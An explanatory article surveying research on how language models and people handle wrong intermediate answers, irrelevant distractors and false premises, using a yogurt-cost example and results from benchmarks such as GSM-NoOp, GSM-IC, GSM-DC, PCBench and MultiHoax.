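# Accepting Wrong Intermediate Answers as Premises in Language Models and People

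## What it means to accept a wrong subanswer

Accepting a wrong intermediate answer means using a false result from an earlier stage of a task as a premise, a statement that one reasons from without arguing for it. People do this when they divide work. For example, if an analyst builds a forecast on a sales figure that a colleague mistyped, the forecast comes out wrong even though the analyst's own work is sound. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, do it when they build on wrong search results, database values or output from other models.

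A node is one worker, human or model, that handles one part of a divided task. A subanswer is the answer to one such part, which another node then builds on. The node that produces a subanswer is upstream, and the node that uses it is downstream. Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A model that does this is downstream of itself, since each new step builds on the steps already written.

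### One tree with one wrong number

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on school word problems. One of those problems, slightly adapted, is a convenient example of a tree. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and the shop sells yogurt in packs of four.

- **Root question:** What will Terry spend on yogurt in 30 days?
  - **Node A:** How many packs does he need? The true answer is 15 (60 yogurts, four to a pack). Node A returns 18.
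  - **Node B:** What does a pack cost? Node B reads the shop's price list and returns $5.00, which is right.

The root node receives the original question and the two subanswers, but not the price list. With correct inputs, it would multiply 15 by $5.00 and return $75. Here it receives 18 instead of 15, and four things can happen.

| Outcome | What the root node writes | Final answer | Does the requester learn of the fault? |
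|---|---|---|---|
| Error following | 18 × $5.00 = $90 | $90 | No |
| Silent bypass | He spends $75 | $75 | No |
| Explicit correction | 60 ÷ 4 is 15, not 18; 15 × $5.00 = $75 | $75 | Only by reading the working |
| Flag | Node A's figure of 18 looks wrong, please check it | $75, or none yet | Yes |

In error following, the worker uses the wrong statement and reaches a wrong answer because of it. For example, Yee and colleagues changed the number of packs in a model's chain of thought from 15 to 16, deleted everything after it and let the model carry on. The model continued the number as 16.5, multiplied that by $5.00 and answered $82.50. The 16 is a planted error, a mistake that experimenters insert to measure how often workers detect it.

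An explicit correction appears in the working, where the requester may never look, while a flag goes to whoever set the task or uses the result. The outcomes can also occur together, as when a worker flags the 18 and then multiplies by it anyway. Kraishan (2026) therefore scored noticing, changing course and recovering the task separately in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a study of agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

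Silent bypass is the awkward case because it looks like success. The requester gets the right answer, $75, and has no reason to ask about node A, which stays in use despite getting 60 ÷ 4 wrong. Node A's answer of 18 also stays recorded. If another node uses it to decide whether the 16 packs on the shelf will last Terry the month, that node will answer no, when the right answer is yes.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, apparently by accident published an example in which a wrong subanswer is stated but not used. The group was splitting up arithmetic problems for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and wrote sample solutions for the model to imitate. One sample states that f(5) = 5, but then computes with 44, the true value of f(5), and gets the correct answer, 260. All five sample lines in that prompt contain a false intermediate number and a correct final one, so checking only the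 final numbers would not reveal the errors.

On easy problems silent bypass can be the normal outcome. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the chains of thought of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, and forced it to continue from the altered step. On grade-school arithmetic the model reached the right answer without mentioning the fault in 94.5% of continuations. It corrected the fault openly in 1.6% and followed it in 3.9%. Anyone scoring final answers alone would have seen about 96% success and learned almost nothing about the planted errors. (Harder tasks produced far more error following.)

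Those percentages are uncertain because distinguishing bypass from correction is partly a matter of judgement. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the cases. When they reworded its instructions, the share of bypasses among continuations that had not followed the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, though the count of followed errors did not change. Two human annotators sorted a sample of 500 and agreed with each other on 97.4% of it. When they disagreed with the original labels, it was mostly because they chose bypass where the model had chosen correction, so open corrections are probably rarer than those labels suggest.

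### What the receiver could have known

The root node could have caught the 18, because the question gives the number of yogurts per day, the number of days and the size of a pack, which together contradict node A. Another problem from Yee and colleagues has an error that is even easier to fix. The question gives a yield of 5 tons of grapes per acre and the altered chain of thought has 7, so the model only has to look back and copy the correct number. In both cases, a careful worker could find the mistake using only its own input, without knowing anything about yogurt or grapes.

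Suppose that node A is right and node B returns a price of $500 a pack. The question gives no price, so the root node cannot check the figure by recomputing it. General knowledge still contradicts it, since no ordinary shop charges $500 for four yogurts. Whether a worker detects this kind of error depends on what that worker knows. A price of $9 might seem wrong to a dairy buyer but not to most other people.

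Finally, suppose node B takes the price from an adjacent line of the price list and returns $5.20. The root node multiplies this by 15 and returns $78, which is wrong. Nothing in the root node's input or its knowledge of yogurt contradicts $5.20.

The root node cannot detect this last error, however careful it is, because it receives the same words whether the shop charges $5.20 and node B read the list correctly, or the shop charges $5.00 and node B misread it. Whatever procedure it follows, the root node will therefore object to $5.20 equally often in both situations. A general distrust of node B does not help, because it applies to node B's correct prices as well.

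New information helps. If the root node can open the price list, its input contradicts $5.20 and the error becomes an ordinary one. "Within reach" therefore includes what a worker can look up as well as what it already has.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, ran into this limit when they built a test for shopping agents. They listed seven types of plausible wrong value, such as a neighbouring product category or a similar but incorrect item, and tested six. They left out the seventh, a value that was once correct but is now out of date, because an agent can recognise one only from earlier or dated evidence, which their agents did not have. Agents could verify values of the six tested types but often failed to do so.

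Zhang and colleagues use the term "silent error" for a plausible wrong value that arrives without a failure message, much as *Tools Fail* (2024) did two years earlier. A silent error is easy to confuse with a silent bypass, in which the worker, rather than the tool, gives no sign that anything went wrong.

Automatic checks also catch only some faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector that compares tool outputs with a set of rules. It caught 25 of the 30 faults that the rules could express as conditions on structured values, but only 6 of the 27 that were in plausible text.

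This matters most for factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought developed as a way to solve a hard problem by combining small contributions from many workers who each see little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate parts of it to 100 fast copies, each of which may delegate in turn. Dividing the work like this takes away the context that would let a worker see that a subanswer is wrong. If the root node had received only "18 packs" and "$5.00 a pack", without Terry's eating habits, it could not have noticed that 18 was wrong. In an experiment with human workers, Ought told some judges to assume that the subclaims they were shown were true.

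Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break questions into subquestions, answer each one in a separate context and then combine the subanswers. When they planted mistakes in the written reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time, against 9.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. They wanted the answer to depend more on the stated reasoning, because a reader can check an answer through its reasoning only if the answer depends on it. But this dependence also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to change the final answer.

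### Counting detections, and the need for a baseline

Two rates describe how well a worker detects wrong inputs:

- hit rate = wrong inputs that the worker flags ÷ all wrong inputs
- false alarm rate = correct inputs that the worker flags ÷ all correct inputs

A worker's hit rate, the share of wrong inputs it flags, means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of right inputs it flags. A worker that flags every input has a hit rate of 100% but is useless. Both rates are needed to separate sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong inputs from right ones) from bias (a general readiness to object).

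Kraishan's study shows how much a false alarm rate can change the interpretation of a detection rate. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, and in some trials a tool returned a corrupted value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one element missing. The models treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of those trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had planted no error. Some of those reports were legitimate because the test environments produced real errors, such as failed logins, so the true false alarm rate is probably lower. When the tool returned an explicit error message, the models reacted in 91.3% of trials. Kraishan counted any sign in a model's next words that it saw a problem, which is a weaker standard than requiring the model to alert the requester.

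Counting how often workers follow wrong subanswers does not show how often those subanswers cause wrong final answers. Suppose the root node answers $90 after receiving 18. If the worker there often fails at such questions, it might have answered wrongly without any subanswer. To measure the wrong subanswer's effect, an experimenter needs a baseline in which the same worker answers the same question without the error.

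Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, show what happens to the numbers. They gave a model, gpt-4o-mini, a set of database-query tasks together with an upstream model's draft answer. The draft was wrong on 92 items, and on 86 of those the receiving model's answer was wrong too. Without a baseline, that reads as 93% error following. Gong and colleagues also ran the receiver with the draft hidden:

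| Receiver's answer on the 92 items | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong with the draft and wrong without it | 75 |
| Right without the draft, wrong with it | 11 |
| Right with the draft and right without it | 6 |

So wrong drafts made the receiver miss 11 of the 17 items it could answer correctly alone. This 65% rate measures how often a wrong draft misleads a worker able to answer, though the sample is small. The same 11 items are 12% of the 92, which measures the damage wrong drafts did in this particular pipeline.

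Different baselines measure different things. Gong and colleagues removed the upstream message, which in the yogurt tree would mean withholding node A's number and seeing whether the root node can still work out 15. Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct value instead. They froze an agent's work at 167 points and continued each from three versions of the same history, one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an open failure. Across ten models, the plausible wrong value cut task success to roughly half of what it was with the correct value. This design measures how much a wrong value lowers success compared with a correct one, but not whether the agent could have succeeded with no value at all.

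It takes less work to keep only questions that the model has already answered correctly, then plant the error. Yee and colleagues did this, as did Jia and Mu, who discarded about a third of their questions. The remaining questions are easier for the model, so the results are weaker evidence about hard ones. Yee and colleagues also checked by hand that each planted error would change the final answer if the model followed it. If the root question had been whether Terry spends more than $50, the answer would be yes with either 15 or 18 packs, so a correct answer would not show that the model had detected the error.

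One clean run is an unreliable baseline because language models often behave differently on the same input. Kraishan compared pairs of fault-free runs of the same task by the same model and found that they ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Judged against a single earlier run, more than a third of these fault-free runs would have been counted as failures to recover from a fault. To guard against this, Gong and colleagues classed an item as solvable only if the receiver, working alone, got it right in at least two of three runs.

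## Irrelevant and misleading details in a problem

A worker can reach a wrong answer even when every statement it receives is true, by using a detail it should have ignored. A distractor is true or harmless material that isn't needed for the answer but is likely to mislead the worker.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted those five and answered 185.

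The problem belongs to a set called GSM-NoOp, named after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. They added to each a remark that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

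In many of the errors, the model turned the remark into an arithmetic operation. In one problem, for example, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Some of the remarks are less clearly irrelevant. In one problem, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person could easily read the question the same way, so ambiguous wording may explain part of the measured loss in accuracy.

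The same thing can happen in a divided task when an upstream node returns more information than the downstream node needs. Suppose node B in the yogurt tree returns that a pack costs $5.00 and that the shop cut its price by 10% last month. The root node should still multiply 15 by $5.00. If it takes off another 10%, it returns $67.50, even though the answers from nodes A and B were both correct.

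### GSM-IC: one sentence added to an easy problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, had measured this effect a year earlier. They took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. The sentence varied in three ways:

- **Topic:** it was about the subject of the problem or about something else, such as a person's shoe size.
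- **Names:** it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger.
- **Numbers:** its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

Combining these options produced 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues tested Codex and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models now several generations old, on 4,000 of them. Given one worked example with step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with a distractor. It answered every tested version with a distractor correctly for only 6 of the 100 original problems.

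The topic of the added sentence affected accuracy most. Codex solved 63.1% of problems when the sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence used a name connected to one in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%), while the size of the number in the sentence made little difference (70.2% against 74.6%).

Several simple measures recovered part of the loss:

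| Method, with Codex | Problems solved | Original problems solved under every distractor |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 72.4% | 6 of 100 |
| Worked example that itself contains a distractor | 76.8% | 14 of 100 |
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15 of 100 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 88.1% | 30 of 100 |

The majority vote, known as self-consistency, helped most, though it requires 20 times as many attempts. At least one of the 20 attempts was right for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

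Shi and colleagues also tried least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits the problem into subquestions and answers them in order. With Codex, this was more robust than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It solved 77.5% of problems overall, and it solved 18 of the 100 original problems under every distractor. But a distractor can also affect how the model splits the problem. In one example, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. The correct answer is that Maria spends $48 a year on soap. The model's first subquestion was how much she spends on soap every *ten* months, and its final answer was $960. If separate workers had answered the subquestions, the error would already have been in the questions they received.

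### GSM-DC: controlling the number of distractors

GSM-IC's problems are short, and each has only one distractor. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of problems made with a program that varies both the number of distractors and the length of the solution.

The program represents each problem as a graph. Each point is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. The program draws a graph without loops and picks out the path that leads to the answer. It then adds extra quantities, with arrows running only from existing quantities to new ones. Nothing on the solution path depends on an extra quantity, so the answer stays the same. Finally, the program turns the arrows into sentences and shuffles them.

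One of the resulting problems, in slightly simpler words, reads:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. *(distractor)*
- Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus equals its T&T Supermarkets, its Meat Markets and Science Park's Zion Markets added together. *(distractor)*
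- Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.
- How many Meat Markets does Arts Campus have?

The solution path runs from 3 T&T Supermarkets to 4 Zion Markets to 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the recorded answer is 1. Unlike the remark about small kiwis, the sentence about Seafood Supermarkets describes a valid calculation, but the solution doesn't need it.

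Because the program has the solution path, it can score a model's working as well as its answer. *Path accuracy* is the share of problems in which the model uses every quantity it needs and no others. *Step accuracy* also requires every calculation to be right.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On problems with five reasoning steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models learned from examples. Guessing may also have raised final-answer accuracy, since there are only five possible answers.

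Distractors did more harm on longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the trend with a power law in which the error rate is proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ is the model's sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems. The formula can only be a rough guide. If the error rate is 100% minus step accuracy, it is 57% with one distractor, and an exponent of 0.49 would put it above 100% with four.

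Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, on 30,000 generated problems. When the training problems had no distractors but the test problems did, the model found the right path in 41.3% of cases and got the whole solution right in 35.9%. It chose the wrong path in 58.7% of cases and made an arithmetic mistake on the right path in the other 5.4%. After training on a mixture of distractor levels, it found the right path in 74.7% of cases and got the whole solution right in 73.2%, so only 1.5% had the right path but wrong arithmetic.

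Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the wrong quantities. Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors also disrupt arithmetic. The evidence for this is weaker because they compared two differently trained models rather than problems with and without distractors.

The amount of distraction in training mattered too. The table shows step accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps, the lengths covered in training, and on longer ones of 16 to 22 steps:

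| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Longer, no distractors | Longer, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Few distractors | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length and raised it from 13.2% to 18.6% on longer ones, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors improved accuracy on the shorter distracting problems but lowered it everywhere else. Yang and colleagues also added a second model that scored partial solutions and steered the search towards the better ones, which raised the best model's accuracy on long distracting problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

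### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires the worker to find one fact before it can look for the next. Suppose the question is which town Terry's yogurt comes from. The worker must first find out which dairy makes the yogurt, and then where that dairy is. It has one document saying that Hilltop Dairy makes the yogurt, and another saying that Valley Dairy makes the cheese on the next shelf. If the worker settles on Valley Dairy, it will correctly look up that company's address when it needed Hilltop Dairy's.

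In a divided task, a node that receives only "Valley Dairy" and has to find the town cannot catch this mistake, just as the root node could not catch the misread price of $5.20.

Distractors have troubled question-answering systems for a long time. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Jia and Liang misled such systems by adding distracting sentences. More recent results come from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, who added distractors to 11 existing test sets, including two of multi-hop questions, MuSiQue and MultihopRAG. Some distractors were random documents. Others were "hard negatives", which a language model wrote for each question so that they resembled it without helping to answer it. Scores on MuSiQue were:

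| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Adding a random document barely lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on clean questions, but adding a hard negative cut it by more than half. The effect was similar on MultihopRAG, where a hard negative lowered its score from 84.0 to 33.0. On AIME, a mathematics competition, its score only dropped from 87.7 to 83.2. One possible reason is that a competition problem states what is given, while a multi-hop question requires picking the right entity out of the documents. But DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well with hard negatives on both multi-hop sets, and its AIME score fell from 76.0 to 41.4.

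These scores are limited evidence about distractors. A passage written by a language model may contain false statements, so some models may have been misinformed rather than distracted. The scores also count wrong final answers, but not how many of them involved a wrong intermediate entity.

Training helped less here than on GSM-DC. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for identifying the useful information in its input. With hard negatives, its average score over all 11 test sets rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Its score on MuSiQue rose only from 17.5 to 20.5, while an ordinary reward for correct answers raised it to 22.4.

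### Whether longer reasoning helps

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that more reasoning can make a model worse at noticing that a detail is irrelevant. Their questions were trivial counting problems whose answer was always 2. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and then asks how many fruits you have. The distractors were either mathematical statements, for example about probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

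Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost perfectly accurate when it reasoned little or not at all. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less with mathematical distractors, perhaps partly because it wrote less, and improved with code distractors when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

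DeepSeek-R1's accuracy declined the most, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors. To measure this, Gema and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. The longest answers were the least accurate, but they may have been long because the model was already confused. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy did not decline this way, but Claude Opus 4's did. Claude Opus 4's decline is therefore better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

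In their written reasoning, models often began reasoning about the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. Gema and colleagues also noticed that models worked through all the information in the prompt. They note that this may be desirable in general, even though it produces wrong answers here.

The effect of longer reasoning depends on the test. On GSM-IC, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so these 2023 problems no longer cause much trouble for reasoning models from 2025. But Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on their noisier inputs. When they gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator, results improved on clean inputs but got worse on inputs with distractors, apparently because the models accepted whatever the tools returned.

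How a model uses extra computation may matter more than how much it uses. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, voting over 20 separate attempts recovered much of the lost accuracy. Irrelevant details can affect separate attempts differently, so a vote can filter out some of the errors, while a model making one long attempt keeps building on what it has already written. However, the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

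Irrelevant text can also make a model lose track of a value it is carrying from step to step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to add two numbers and update a running count. Without irrelevant text, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, although errors in processing individual records stayed below 1%.

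Irrelevance may not have caused the counting errors. A shorter block of record codes, which the model needed for another part of the task, also made the count wrong in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before each record prevented the errors. Serval's results come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

None of these experiments tested a frontier model released in 2026. The newest ones tested models from 2025, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unknown.

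### Does distraction show that models do not reason?

Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as support for the broad hypothesis that language models do not reason logically but reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data. They also suggest that the problems in the training data included only the information needed to solve them, which allows a narrower explanation. A model trained on such problems would learn to use every number it is given, and would keep doing so when one of them is irrelevant. On this explanation, the model's distraction is a learned habit and is weak evidence about whether it can reason.

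Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested what it is about an added sentence that does the harm. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their no-op problems, so Qu and Gomes wrote new ones with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. They also wrote harmless filler sentences, some with the same number as the no-op remark and some with no number at all:

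| Sentence added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Filler without a number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Filler with the same number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Information that requires one more step | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| No-op remark | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra text alone did almost no harm. An irrelevant number did some harm, and a remark that sounded like part of the calculation did far more. Both models did better when the problem required an extra step than when it included one they had to leave out.

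The wording of the remarks also matters. Gemma-2-9B lost 30 percentage points in this test but lost 57 on the original no-op problems, although the two tests also used different prompts.

Qu and Gomes then looked for the source of the error inside Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They took problems that the model solved when a filler sentence was added but failed when a no-op remark was added. While the model worked on the failed version, they overwrote its internal representation of the question with the one from the solved version. Doing this in the first 22 layers restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that, between those layers, the model settles which operations to perform. The remark therefore seems to corrupt the model's plan for the calculation rather than its grasp of the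 story or its arithmetic.

They also identified 134 attention heads, components that move information between words, that counteracted the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failed problems. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so some of the improvement did not depend on which heads were doubled. The advantage over random heads was smaller in the two other models they tested.

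Qu and Gomes conclude that distraction is a local fault in an otherwise orderly process. This counts against the idea that the model's reasoning breaks down as a whole, but it does not rule out pattern matching. A model could form its plan by matching phrases to operations, such as "smaller" to subtraction. The results in the table fit that explanation and a learned habit equally well.

A better way to separate the two is to test whether training can remove the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that it could. They showed models either eight solved versions of the same question without the remark or eight solved problems with other irrelevant remarks. Neither helped Llama3-8B, though some other models did much better after seeing the solved versions of the same question. Shi and colleagues had more success with both examples and instructions, but their distractors were easier.

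The training experiments on GSM-DC are the strongest evidence that using irrelevant details is a habit. On problems of familiar length, distractors lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score by 46 percentage points after training on clean problems, but by only about 4 points after training with many distractors. On problems longer than those in its training, distractors lowered the score of the distractor-trained model by about 1 point, though it failed most of these problems with or without them. The model had learned to ignore irrelevant quantities without learning to solve long problems. These results come from one very small model on computer-generated problems, and Lee and colleagues' gains on MuSiQue were modest, so the finding may not generalise far.

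Irrelevant information distracts people too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. Few would conclude that those people cannot reason. When irrelevant details distract a model, that is good evidence that it will misuse some of the information it receives, but not enough to show that it does not reason.

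## False premises in a question

A false premise is harder to deal with than a distractor, because the question depends on it and a worker can't simply ignore it. Suppose someone asks what year Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His Nobel Prize was in physics, so a worker who replies "1921", the year of that prize, has accepted a false claim that the question implies but doesn't state.

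Linguists call a statement a presupposition if it has to be true for a question to have an answer. Presuppositions are easy to miss because a person can reject a sentence and still accept what it presupposes. For example, someone who says "no, Einstein did not enjoy his Nobel Prize in Chemistry" has still accepted that he won that prize. To challenge the presupposition, whoever is answering has to say that the question is wrong instead of answering it.

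People accept most presuppositions without question, and conversation would be very slow if they didn't. If a colleague says she has to pick up her sister, nobody asks whether she has one. The philosopher David Lewis described this habit, called accommodation, in 1979. It also leads people to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

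A wrong subanswer becomes a presupposition when someone writes it into the next question. In the yogurt tree, node A wrongly returns 18 packs. If the next question is "What will Terry pay for the 18 packs he needs?", the 18 is a false premise, like Einstein's chemistry prize, and a worker who answers $90 has accepted it. But "What do 18 packs cost at $5.00 each?" presupposes nothing about Terry's needs, and $90 is the correct answer to it. The mistake is then in the choice of question, so the worker can't find it by checking the question's premises.

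The first tests of language models used obvious falsehoods. FalseQA (2023) includes questions such as how many eyes the sun has. CREPE, from about the same time, took its questions from Reddit, such as one that wrongly assumes power plants store electric current. Early models often failed on FalseQA's questions, but Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) note in *MultiHoax* that later models handle them easily. Newer tests therefore use falsehoods that are harder to spot.

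### Premise critique

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, define the ability that such a test should measure. They call it premise critique:

- An input is a pair *I* = (*P*, *Q*), where *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} is a set of premises and *Q* is a question based on them.
- *F*(*P*) is the set of flaws in the premises, such as contradictions or inaccuracies. The input is flawed if *F*(*P*) is not empty.
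- A valid critique is a piece of text that identifies a specific flaw in *F*(*P*) and explains it clearly. *S*(*I*) is the set of all valid critiques of the input.
- A model that produces the output *O* shows premise critique if Components(*O*) ∩ *S*(*I*) ≠ ∅. In words, at least one piece of the output is a valid critique.

Suppose the yogurt problem also includes the false premise that Terry needs 18 packs. To pass the test, a worker must identify the flaw, for example by writing "60 ÷ 4 is 15, so he can't need 18." "Please check your numbers" is too vague to count. A worker who identifies the flaw passes even if they then multiply by 18, while one who silently bypasses the premise fails even with the correct answer of $75.

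To apply the definition, Li and colleagues built PCBench, a set of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, from grade school to olympiad. The problems contain four kinds of error:

- **Contradictory premise:** A library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. An added sentence says that 20% are in German.
- **Contradictory inference:** Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, and a skein is 364 yards long, so she uses 91 yards. An added sentence says that she used 182.
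- **Flawed partial solution:** A sound problem comes with the first steps of a solution, one of which is wrong. The model has to finish the solution.
- **Flawed solution followed by another question:** A sound problem comes with a faulty worked solution, and the model has to answer a related question that does not concern the fault.

Each problem came in two flawed versions, one without comment and one with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the answers. The table shows eight of the models:

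| Model | Critique without being asked | Critique on request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Every model did much better when told to look for false premises. The improvement was largest for o4-mini, which was one of the best models with the instruction and the worst without it. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage.

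Direct contradictions were the easiest errors to catch, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged more than 55% of them unprompted. All the models did worst on flawed partial solutions, which are the closest of the four error types to a wrong subanswer. Errors were also harder to catch in more difficult problems. DeepSeek-V3's unprompted rate fell from about 48% on the grade-school problems to 29% on the hardest, which was still the highest rate among the leading models.

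These figures measure only how often models object to flawed problems. Li and colleagues also ran the models on the original, correct problems, but used those runs to compare answer lengths. None of their four measures counts how often a model objects to a correct problem, so we don't know whether the instruction to check leads to more false objections.

On the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens (word fragments) when the premises were correct and 2,590 when they were flawed. The instruction to check gave the model permission to object and removed most of the extra reasoning, reducing the average for flawed problems to 1,014 tokens.

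### Falsehoods that take several steps to find

In PCBench, everything needed to find the error is in the input. MultiHoax tests false premises that a model can detect only by using world knowledge and a step of inference.

One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's 125 kg freestyle at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The false premise is easy to miss, because a worker must first identify these as the 2016 Games in Rio and then recall that no Iranian won the 125 kg class there. Hassan Yazdani won a freestyle gold for Iran in Rio, but at 74 kg.

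Shafiei and colleagues wrote 700 such questions with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering seven countries and ten subjects, and human reviewers checked them. Each question offers three plausible wrong answers (in this example, three real Iranian wrestlers, including Yazdani) and "I do not know", which counts as correct. When a model chose "I do not know", the researchers prompted it again for the reason, which could be a lack of knowledge or false information in the question.

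| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Gave the false premise as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 6% |

Random guessing among four options would produce "I do not know" 25% of the time, so only two of the six models beat chance. The second column is unlikely to be a share of all the questions, because GPT-4o's figure is higher than the share of questions that reached the second prompt. If it is a share of the "I do not know" answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the false premise in only about 11% of all questions, and GPT-4o in about 6%.

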